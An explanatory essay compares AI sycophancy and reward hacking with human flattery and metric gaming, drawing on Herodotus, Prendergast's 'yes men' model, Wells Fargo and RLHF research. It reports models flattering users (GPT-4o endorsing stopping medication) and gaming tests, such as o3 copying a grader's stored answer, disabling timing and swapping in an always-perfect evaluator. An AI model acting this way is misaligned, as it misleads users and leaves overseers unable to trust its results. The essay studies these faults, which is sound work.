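# Sycophancy and reward hacking compared with courtier flattery and self-dealing: do human safeguards carry over?

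## Flattery, self-dealing and their AI counterparts

Sycophancy and reward hacking are two common faults in AI systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A sycophantic system tells people what they want to hear. A system that hacks its reward gets a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. Sycophancy resembles a courtier's flattery of a king, and reward hacking resembles an official's abuse of a position of trust. Courts, companies and legal systems have built safeguards against such people over many centuries, but it is unclear whether those safeguards have any effect on AI systems.

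### Two pairs of cases

In the 480s BC the Persian king Xerxes called his nobles together and announced that he would invade Greece. According to Herodotus's *Histories*, he promised precious gifts to whoever brought the best-equipped army, then invited opinions so that he would not seem to be imposing his own will. The general Mardonius answered that Xerxes surpassed every Persian, past and future. The other nobles kept quiet until the king's uncle, Artabanus, spoke against the invasion, which later failed.

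In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, one user said they had described a joke business selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists worse reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

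The second pair involves a target. Suppose a health ministry orders that no patient may wait more than four hours in an emergency department, and counts the wait from when the patient enters. A hospital manager who cannot treat people any faster can meet the target on paper by leaving them in ambulances outside, but they still wait as long as before.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a similar case. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer for comparison. The code that o3 wrote found this stored answer and returned it instead of computing its own. It also disabled the step that let the timer measure real running time, so the kernel looked both correct and almost infinitely fast.

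### What the words mean

Flattery is praise or agreement that a speaker offers, sincerely or not, to please someone who has something to give. Mardonius was probably a sincere flatterer, at least about the war with Greece. Herodotus writes that Xerxes was reluctant at first and that Mardonius, the Persian with the most influence over him, pressed for war.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to shift its answer towards what the listener believes or wants to hear, without a reason that bears on the truth. A change of answer is not enough by itself. If a user points out an arithmetic slip, the model ought to change its answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the idea into two conditions that a model must meet to count as free of sycophancy. Let Q be a question, C some evidence and P a piece of social pressure, such as a claim to authority, and write π for the probabilities that the model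 assigns to its possible answers. Pressure alone must change nothing:

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)

And if the evidence C gives way to evidence C′ for the opposite answer, the probabilities must move, whatever the pressure:

π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q)

A model that never changes its answer meets the first condition but fails the second. The first seems too strict for general use, though, because a person's word is sometimes evidence. A pharmacist who insists on a dosage, for example, probably knows something relevant. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, describe an alternative from Atwell and colleagues, who count as sycophancy only the part of a shift that goes beyond what a perfectly rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. This allows for the pharmacist's knowledge, but someone has to decide how far a rational reasoner would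 have shifted.

Self-dealing means using a position of trust to benefit oneself at the expense of the person one is meant to serve. The standard example is a trustee who sells the trust's house to himself at a low price, and the law of loyalty exists largely to prevent this. Metric gaming is a looser notion. It means raising a measured result without improving what the measure stands for, whoever benefits. The hospital manager is gaming a metric, but a court might not find self-dealing, because he may have taken nothing for himself.

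Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the people who set up the scoring did not intend and would reject. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, defines it similarly and explains that because the reward captures only part of the goal, training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution.

This looks much more like metric gaming than self-dealing. There is a gap between the measure and the goal, and the effort goes into the measure. Private gain is hard to find. A reward in training is a number that a program uses to adjust the model, and the model cannot spend it. METR points out that the models in its tests did not receive even that reward for their scores, and it interprets the cheating as a habit left over from training. The behavior does share one feature with self-dealing, which is the misuse of access given for a job. On another task, o3 used its access to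 the computer to replace the evaluating program with a version that always returned a perfect score, rather like a trustee who signs off his own accounts.

A simple example of reward hacking comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). A programmer asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the tests wrongly requires it to reject 7, so the function can pass only if it makes an exception for 7. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of existing coding problems in this way and told the models to put the written specification above the tests, so any pass meant cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems in a set built from real software projects and 2.9% in a set of shorter puzzles.

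Newer models still try to cheat. Gui found in November 2026 that nearly every coding model in his study searched for the finished solution to hard tasks, even though he had removed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of the model's attempts at a large family of coding tasks in its training, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. The models tried to cheat far more often, at rates of roughly 20% to 28% for every model that Anthropic compared on shared tasks.

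These figures depend on what the researcher counts as cheating. Gui counts a model as honest when it reproduces a fix it remembers from training, but as cheating when it searches a project's raw storage for deleted versions. METR's count includes some runs in which the model looked for an answer file that did not exist. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which an AI had to get a piece of software running, found a component missing and made a replacement. The tests passed only because of this replacement. A human contractor might do the same and call it a workaround, and whether that was honest would depend largely on whether he told the client.

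### Approval as a score

Sycophancy can count as reward hacking when approval is the proxy, or measurable stand-in, for a good answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-up was supposed to indicate a good answer, but users could also give one to an answer that simply pleased them, so such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

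The link predates that episode. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2021 essay in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra applied the word "sycophants" to people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term "or satisfy the letter of your instructions". That description covers both the chatbot and the coding model. But the chatbot has to satisfy a person, and flattery works on a person's opinion of himself, so it has no effect on the software tests that the coding model has to pass.

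### How far "sycophancy" stretches

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean quite different things. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the AI defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers covered the most obvious kind, in which a model contradicts a correct answer to agree with the user's mistake. Only one covered answers that lower the standard, without saying so, to suit the user's supposed ability.

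They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Slanting an answer towards the user's opinion was rated about as sycophantic as agreeing outright (1.20 and 1.13), but deference to the person through tone or softened criticism was rated close to neutral (0.14). Individual experts differed a lot, and the reliability of a single rater was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but this is less striking given that participants had to have published on sycophancy or a related subject.

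The disagreement affects how models are ranked. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, SycEval and ELEPHANT, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and the other as the least. SycEval tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, while ELEPHANT measures validation and framing in personal advice. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, treat agreement and praise as separate behaviours, and found that they could increase or decrease each one independently inside a model. So a safeguard that fixes one kind of sycophancy may well have no effect on another.

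Some definitions of sycophancy cover more behaviour because they do not require a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a response as sycophantic if the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards that cue, and some independent judgement or needed correction is lost as a result. Warmth alone does not qualify under this definition. Anthropic scores its models on "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", which includes grovelling apology. If sycophancy means shifting an answer without a reason that bears on the truth, it includes inflated praise for a bad poem, because praise is a judgement of the poem, but excludes ordinary friendliness.

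A different objection is that the word "sycophancy" implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that it traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, go further and propose replacing it. They argue that sycophants, from the Athenian informer onwards, have always acted for a purpose, that language models have no purposes, and that "complacent" would put the responsibility back on developers. The point about responsibility is a good one, but they assert that models have no aims more than they demonstrate it. "Complacent" suits a model that lets a false premise stand, but it fits poorly when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects, since that model has changed its position. Ye and colleagues follow the more common practice of using "sycophancy"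 for a pattern in what models produce, without assuming anything about intent.

### How developers train a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not consistently answer questions. They then train it to imitate example answers written by people or existing models.

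Developers then train the model using scores. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers. Usually a separate model learns to predict those picks, and its predictions serve as scores for new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The best-known combination of the two is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Scores can also come from tests instead of preferences. For coding, as Gui describes, the model gets a snapshot of a software project and a description of a fault, and the grader scores its repair by running hidden tests. No human has to judge the result, so developers can do this on a very large scale.

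The principal is the person who wants the work done, and the delegate is the person or AI that does it. Economists call the delegate an "agent", but in AI that word usually means a system that carries out many steps by itself. Xerxes was a principal and Mardonius his delegate. A chatbot has at least two principals, the company and the user, and a thumbs-up button makes the user a grader as well. Xerxes also had both roles, since he needed good advice and handed out the gifts.

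### What human safeguards assume

Safeguards against flatterers and cheats usually assume that the wrongdoer has a motive other people can recognise. An investigator who suspects a purchasing manager asks who gains from the contract. Plutarch's test for a flatterer is to hide or reverse one's opinion and see whether the adviser follows. It works because wanting to please makes a flatterer predictable.

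Human safeguards also assume that the checker does not share the motive of the person being checked. Artabanus told Xerxes that a king cannot choose the better opinion unless he hears opposing ones, just as people judge gold by comparing pieces. Herodotus adds that Artabanus dared to speak because he was the king's uncle. Presumably he needed the king's favour less than the men who stayed silent.

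Human safeguards also assume a penalty that the wrongdoer wants to avoid. Machiavelli advised a prince to show anger at anyone who kept the truth from him. Erasmus compared flattering a prince to tampering with his coinage and considered the death penalty for it, as Elizabeth Stice recounts in Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants*. Fear of punishment does not always work as intended, even on people. Herodotus writes that after the Persian fleet lost at Salamis, Mardonius expected to be punished for having talked the king into the war, and decided it was better to conquer Greece or die trying.

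Some safeguards work without assuming that a wrongdoer has a familiar motive, an independent checker or something to lose. A locked cash drawer, for example, stops a thief whatever his motive. Audits, fines and conflict-of-interest rules each rely on at least one of these assumptions, and all three are in doubt with AI. A model may have no motive in the ordinary sense. Its checker is often another model with similar training. It has no salary or liberty to lose, although its developers can retrain it.

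If human safeguards carry over to AI anywhere, they should do so for flattery and self-dealing, because the behaviour and the conditions that bring it on look much the same in people and in machines. In both cases, the reward depends on approval or a number. The AI versions are also unusually easy to study. An experimenter can ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion attached, or set it an impossible test, and repeat the trial thousands of times. METR found that models spelled out much of their cheating in what they wrote. The likeness has limits, however. When METR offered people money for high scores on its tasks, it knew of only one who cheated in the way the models did, though a few bent the rules in cruder ways, such as starting the clock late.

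We would therefore learn more from a safeguard's failure than from its success. If a safeguard does not work on the faults most like those it was built for, there is little reason to trust it with faults that have no human precedent, such as thousands of copies of one model making the same bad decision at once. Success on the familiar faults would still leave open whether the safeguard works on the unprecedented ones.

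## How rewarding approval produces flattery

A subordinate may shade a report towards the boss's opinion even if the boss is not vain and wants the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast (1993) explained that this can happen whenever a boss wants to pay for good work but can judge it only against her own opinion. Preference training puts a language model in a similar position, since the people who compare its answers often do not know which one is right. But a model may also pick up the habit of agreeing before preference training, which would require a different remedy.

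### Why a boss who wants the truth may not get it

Suppose a manager has only imprecise information about what a project is worth, so she asks a worker to investigate. She cannot see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the project's true value in time to settle his pay. She can, however, compare his report with her own estimate. Because both are estimating the same thing, a worker who has investigated carefully will usually be closer to her estimate than one who has guessed. In Prendergast's model, she therefore rewards him when his report is close enough to her estimate (summarised in de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013, *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*).

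This would work well if the worker knew nothing about her estimate. Usually he has some idea of it, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, and he can improve his chance of a bonus by moving his report towards what he thinks she believes. The bonus gives him a reason both to investigate and to misreport what he finds.

A simplified rule, which is not Prendergast's own equation, shows the effect:

report = (1 − b) × own finding + b × guess at the boss's view

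Here b is how far the worker shifts his report towards what he thinks the manager believes, from 0 (honest) to 1 (pure echo). If he finds that the project is worth 10, guesses that the manager believes it is worth 14, and b is 0.4, he reports 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 14 = 11.6.

Suppose he guessed correctly that she believes 14. If she takes his 11.6 as honest and gives both estimates equal weight, she settles on 12.8, whereas an honest report would have brought her to 12. She has counted part of her own opinion as independent evidence. She could undo the shading if she knew both b and his guess, because (11.6 − 0.4 × 14) / 0.6 = 10. But she does not know his guess, so she loses some of what he found even if she knows that he shades his reports. If he had wrongly guessed 16, for example, he would have reported 12.4, and the same correction would have given her about 11.3.

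Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay. A worker on a fixed salary gains nothing by agreeing with his boss, so he may as well tell the truth, but he also gains nothing by investigating hard. The firm has to decide how much effort to give up for honesty. Prendergast also expected conformity to push decisions towards the top of a firm, presumably because delegating is less useful when workers repeat what the boss thinks.

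Other economists doubt that firms face this choice. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty from the worker. And in de Bettignies and Zabojnik's own model, the worker earns his reward only if the final estimate is close to the truth, so he has no reason to echo the manager. Conformity seems to come from paying for closeness to the boss's opinion, not from incentives in general. But paying for accuracy works only if the truth comes out while it can still affect someone's pay. In de Bettignies and Zabojnik's example of a new drug, clinical trials eventually show whether the firm's estimate was good enough, but most advice is never tested this way.

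### Flattered chief executives

Prendergast's argument is theoretical, but there is field evidence that people in business slant what they tell the powerful. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) surveyed chief executives at randomly selected American public companies with more than $100 million in sales, and analysed 451 of them. It also collected responses from 3,135 people in a position to flatter these executives, mostly outside directors and senior managers who did not work under the executive in question.

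On average, these people said they had complimented the executive 3.64 times in the past year in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. They also said they had voiced agreement on a strategic issue that they did not completely share, on average 3.31 times. People may well understate their own flattery, but the executives' counts of the compliments they received closely matched the flatterers' counts. One manager described praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager "didn't mention" that industry conditions had improved at the same time and could have been the main reason for the recovery.

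The flatterers had something to gain. Earlier studies by Westphal and Stern found that people who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were more likely to get the executive's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. Park and colleagues found that executives with prestigious connections received the most flattery, especially from people with fewer connections of their own.

Flattery also seems to have affected the people who received it. Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing executives' ratings of their own strategic judgement with their colleagues' ratings of it. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy over the next two years when their companies were doing badly. Poor results then tended to continue. Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror* that executives who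 received a lot of flattery while their companies underperformed were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

The flattered executives heard about as much bad news as the others. Park et al. counted how often colleagues had passed on negative information about matters such as performance and competitors, and found no significant link with flattery. If this is right, flattery did harm by changing how executives explained the bad news, and giving them more information would not have helped much.

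This evidence is limited because flattery was not assigned at random and its correlation with overconfidence was modest, at 0.24. The results did hold when Park and colleagues controlled for narcissism and, in a smaller sample, for the executive's earlier overconfidence. Their study also doesn't directly test Prendergast's model, since few of the flatterers depended on the executive for their pay. But like Prendergast's worker, they were speaking to someone who both judged what they said and had something to give them.

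### How preference training amplifies agreement

In preference training, a language model is also judged, by a reward model that has learned to predict what judges of this kind choose. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such training makes a model more sycophantic.

Developers want training to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. In the idealised case, the best compromise has a simple form. Let x be a prompt, y an answer, r the learned reward and β the strength of training:

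π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half of the time and corrects it the other half. Every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more reward than every correction, and β is 2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 1 to 1, by e^(2 × 0.2), or about 1.49, so the model now agrees about 60% of the time. If β were 10, it would agree 88% of the time.

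A slight bias among raters is enough to produce such a gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 55% of the time. Training can therefore turn raters' weak preference into a strong tendency in the model. The effect is smaller if the model rarely agreed with the false belief before training. At β = 2, the same gap would raise a 5% rate of agreement to about 7%.

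Rewards vary among real agreeing answers and among real corrections, so training increases agreement exactly when agreement correlates positively with e^(βr) across the model's original answers. When training is gentle (small β), this depends on whether agreeing answers earn more on average. When training is strong (large β), a few exceptional answers can determine the result. Suppose corrections always earn 0.4, while one agreeing answer in ten is so charming that it earns 2 and the rest earn nothing. Agreeing answers then earn only 0.2 on average. If a model starts at 50% agreement, its agreement falls to 49% when β is 0.5 but rises to 74% when β is 2.

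Shapira and colleagues then tested how often the learned reward favours agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and they scored all of them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. They also tried having a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

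So preference training can either increase or reduce flattery, and for most of these prompts the reward favoured the truth. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has, but the selection test suggests that its main prediction holds without them.

The theory also suggests a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is 0.2, the size of the gap. But to apply the penalty, the training program must detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and agreement can be hard to detect when it consists of a tactful omission. Training against a faulty detector may only teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

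### What raters reward

The gap has to come from the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the average strength of raters' preferences between an agreeing answer and a correction, measured in log-odds. Suppose that in nine out of ten such pairs, raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correction 95% of the time. The one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones, so the reward favours correction. Raters who mildly prefer agreement but firmly reject serious errors may therefore do no harm.

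Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. A shared mistake is most likely when the rater and the user are the same person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions. Their conjecture is very close to Prendergast's model, in which the manager judges a report by her own prior estimate.

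Evidence from real comparisons is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research which found that matching the user's views is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of such comparisons. But agreement is often the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. People preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from people in five countries.

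Much of this preference was harmless. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users comparing responses, while HH-RLHF's raters were paid workers who only imagined having written the request. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, although the collections differ in many other ways.

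Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even harmless preferences could make a model sycophantic. If users in the training data are mostly right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may still learn to agree with users who are wrong.

### Flattery before preference training

All of this assumes that preference training causes sycophancy, or at least increases it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by testing three open models at each stage of their training. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), OLMo 3, with 7 billion, and Tülu 3, with 8 billion. They chose these models because the developers publish a copy of the model from each stage and nearly all of the training data.

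Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy. SycEval counts how often a model gives up a correct mathematical or medical answer, and ELEPHANT tests for sycophancy in personal advice. The third, by Perez and colleagues, presents a user who describes his or her beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports, so random choice would match the user about half the time. The table gives the scores in per cent, and a higher score means more sycophancy.

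| Benchmark | Model | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
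| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. In every comparison, the model trained only to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training.

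The models that had only learned to predict text were already quite sycophantic, plausibly because writing tends to be consistent, so a text that opens with someone's political beliefs usually continues to express similar views. Training on example answers then made the models less likely to give up a correct answer, but raised their sycophancy scores on ELEPHANT by 27 to 35 points. Whoever wrote or selected those answers apparently taught the models to defend facts more firmly while being gentler with people.

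The largest late increase in sycophancy came after preference training. OLMo 3's score on the Perez benchmark rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a further round of reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards answers that a program can check. This is some evidence against the idea that sycophancy comes from rewarding approval, though it covers only one model on one benchmark.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with agreeing with the user, and confirmed that adjusting this pattern made the model more or less sycophantic. They measured how strongly each set of training data activated the pattern. For all three models, the top four sets consisted of example answers. The comparison data activated the pattern about as strongly on average in two of the three models, but there was much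 less comparison data. Yang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because data can activate a pattern without having created it.

These results conflict less with Shapira and colleagues' theory than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. The theory predicts an increase in sycophancy only where the reward favours agreement, which was true of fewer than half of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested. Percentage points also understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on the Perez benchmark is only 7.2 points, but it doubles the odds of agreement, which is a larger effect than the factor of 1.49 in the worked example. The results do count against the common assumption that a model is fairly honest until preference training corrupts it.

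### If models copy flattery

Prendergast's worker shades his report because he expects a reward. A model that learned flattery from example answers is more like a young courtier who has read thousands of courtly letters and now writes to everyone in that style. Ending rewards would not change the courtier's style. Similarly, making raters more impartial would prevent only the sycophancy that preference training adds, which was often little or nothing in these models. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers also select and correct the data used in earlier training stages.

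The training stage that causes a fault may not be the best one for fixing it. Preference training lowered sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, although it was not designed to, and could presumably lower it further if raters firmly preferred corrections. Some safeguards work regardless of how the habit began. For instance, rephrasing a user's statement as a neutral question removes the opinion that the model would otherwise echo.

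The effects of copying and reward are also hard to separate. Developers often use existing models to write example answers, and those models may themselves have been trained on human preferences. A new model could then inherit habits that people's approval had shaped in an older one. Yang and colleagues traced sycophancy to a stage of training, but that does not explain why the examples in that stage were flattering.

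It is hard to say how far these results apply to the much larger models that most people use. Studies disagree about the effect of size. Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, while *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a comparison of 17 models in which size strengthened resistance and alignment training weakened it. Training methods also differ. Yang's three models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, without a separate reward model, so they are weak evidence about a model that a company keeps adjusting to feedback from millions of users.

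The best-known case of that kind is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which included a training signal from users' clicks. These users were rating answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues suspect is the worst arrangement. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed. Still, the episode shows that late changes to a large model can make it much more sycophantic, regardless of what it had learned from examples.

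### Why flattery is hard to give up

Companies have a reason to keep some flattery, because users like it. In experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred a sycophantic model to a less sycophantic one. Conversations with sycophantic models also made people less inclined to repair a quarrel and more inclined to rely on the AI. Park and colleagues found a similar effect among chief executives, whose judgement seems to have suffered from praise they had little wish to question. An executive may have a board of directors who notice the problem, but a chatbot's user is often alone with it, and a company that measures success by user satisfaction will not detect the harm.

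Replacing human raters with an AI grader does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound admirable but lead an AI grader to reward sycophancy, and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised the value than when they played it down. This effect is small given that they chose the values for their potential to do harm, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training language models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

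A model can also become more sycophantic without further training. In October 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported a test of 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited them to agree with a doubtful claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In Prendergast's terms, the profile helps the worker guess the boss's view. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier conversation with a different person also made the models more agreeable, while a long analytical text on neutral topics made them slightly less so.

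## How rewarding a measure produces cheating

A coding model trained on hidden tests has no rater to please, but the tests check only part of what a programmer wants. Economists analyzed a version of this problem in human pay long before language models.

### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that tests cover, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

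Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week, half on tested skills and half on everything else. The school then offers a bonus for each hour's worth of progress on tests. Each dollar added to this bonus leads her to spend 80 more minutes a week on tested skills and, because long hours tire her, 40 fewer on everything else. Pupils need both kinds of teaching, so suppose the value of her teaching is the product of the hours she spends on each.

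| Bonus | Hours on tested skills | Hours on the rest | Value of the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| $7.50 | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps in this case because the pupils gain more from the extra work on tested skills than they lose. But when the bonus is $30, the teacher works 60 hours a week and the pupils get nothing of value.

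In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case, a worker finds an hour on either of two duties equally tiring, so any bonus for one draws all of his effort away from the other. In their example of a builder renovating a house, the owner can easily check whether he finishes on time, but not whether he pays attention to detail. If a careless job is worth nothing, the owner does best to pay a flat sum with no bonus for speed. This depends on their assumption that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

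Developers who use reinforcement learning can't choose the flat sum, because a model learns nothing if every attempt earns the same score. They can still try Holmstrom and Milgrom's other main remedy, restricting what else the worker can do, for example by cutting off a model's internet access.

### From neglect to fraud

People can shift their effort toward a rewarded measure without lying. The English health service set waiting-time targets for hospitals. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes research by the economist Graham Cookson, which found that waits fell, but in a way that worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to be readmitted.

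The American bank Wells Fargo set sales goals and paid its staff for selling more products to existing customers. According to the *Consent Order* (2016) of the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, thousands of employees opened accounts or ordered cards without customers' consent. The bank's analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015, found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for such practices.

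Some of the bonuses required that a new account receive money soon after it opened, which would normally suggest that the customer wanted the account. Employees met this condition by temporarily moving money from the customer's other accounts, so a requirement that should have made the measure harder to fake led to a second abuse. In a later $3 billion settlement with the US Department of Justice, the bank admitted that its heavy emphasis on sales volume went back to 1998. The agreed facts also described what senior managers knew.

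Wells Fargo's employees were both gaming a metric and self-dealing, since they earned bonuses at the customers' expense. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model describes neglect better than it describes such fraud. They do mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave her classes the answers to a state test, and they suggest in a footnote treating manipulation of the measure as another activity that takes up a worker's effort.

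### How training selects for cheating

Unlike a banker who opens a fake account, a program can be trained into cheating without knowing what the reward is for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes some early cases. In one, a program learning to play a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the race. Simple programs found such tricks more or less by accident, and training kept them because they scored well.

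The same thing can happen to a coding model. Suppose it cheats in 2% of its attempts at a set of hard tasks, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 20 cheats pass, and so do 49 of the 980 honest attempts. Cheats therefore make up 29% of the 69 passing attempts. If the next model copies the attempts that passed, it will cheat 29% of the time, and 89% of its passing attempts will be cheats.

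Each round of copying changes the odds of cheating by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × (pass rate of cheats / pass rate of honest attempts)

The factor here is 1 / 0.05, or 20, compared with 1.49 in the earlier example of preference training. It depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If honest attempts passed half the time, the factor would be only 2.

| Model | Share of attempts that cheat, if honest attempts pass 5% of the time | The same, if honest attempts pass 50% of the time |
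|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 29% | 3.9% |
| Third | 89% | 7.5% |
| Fourth | 99.4% | 14% |

The example simplifies real training, which usually changes a model in many small steps and makes failed attempts less likely. The model also gets better at succeeding honestly. If the second model's honest attempts passed 50% of the time instead of 5%, cheats would be 45% of its passing attempts, not 89%. Graders catch some cheats too, but when honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, a grader has to fail more than 95% of cheats before cheating starts to decline.

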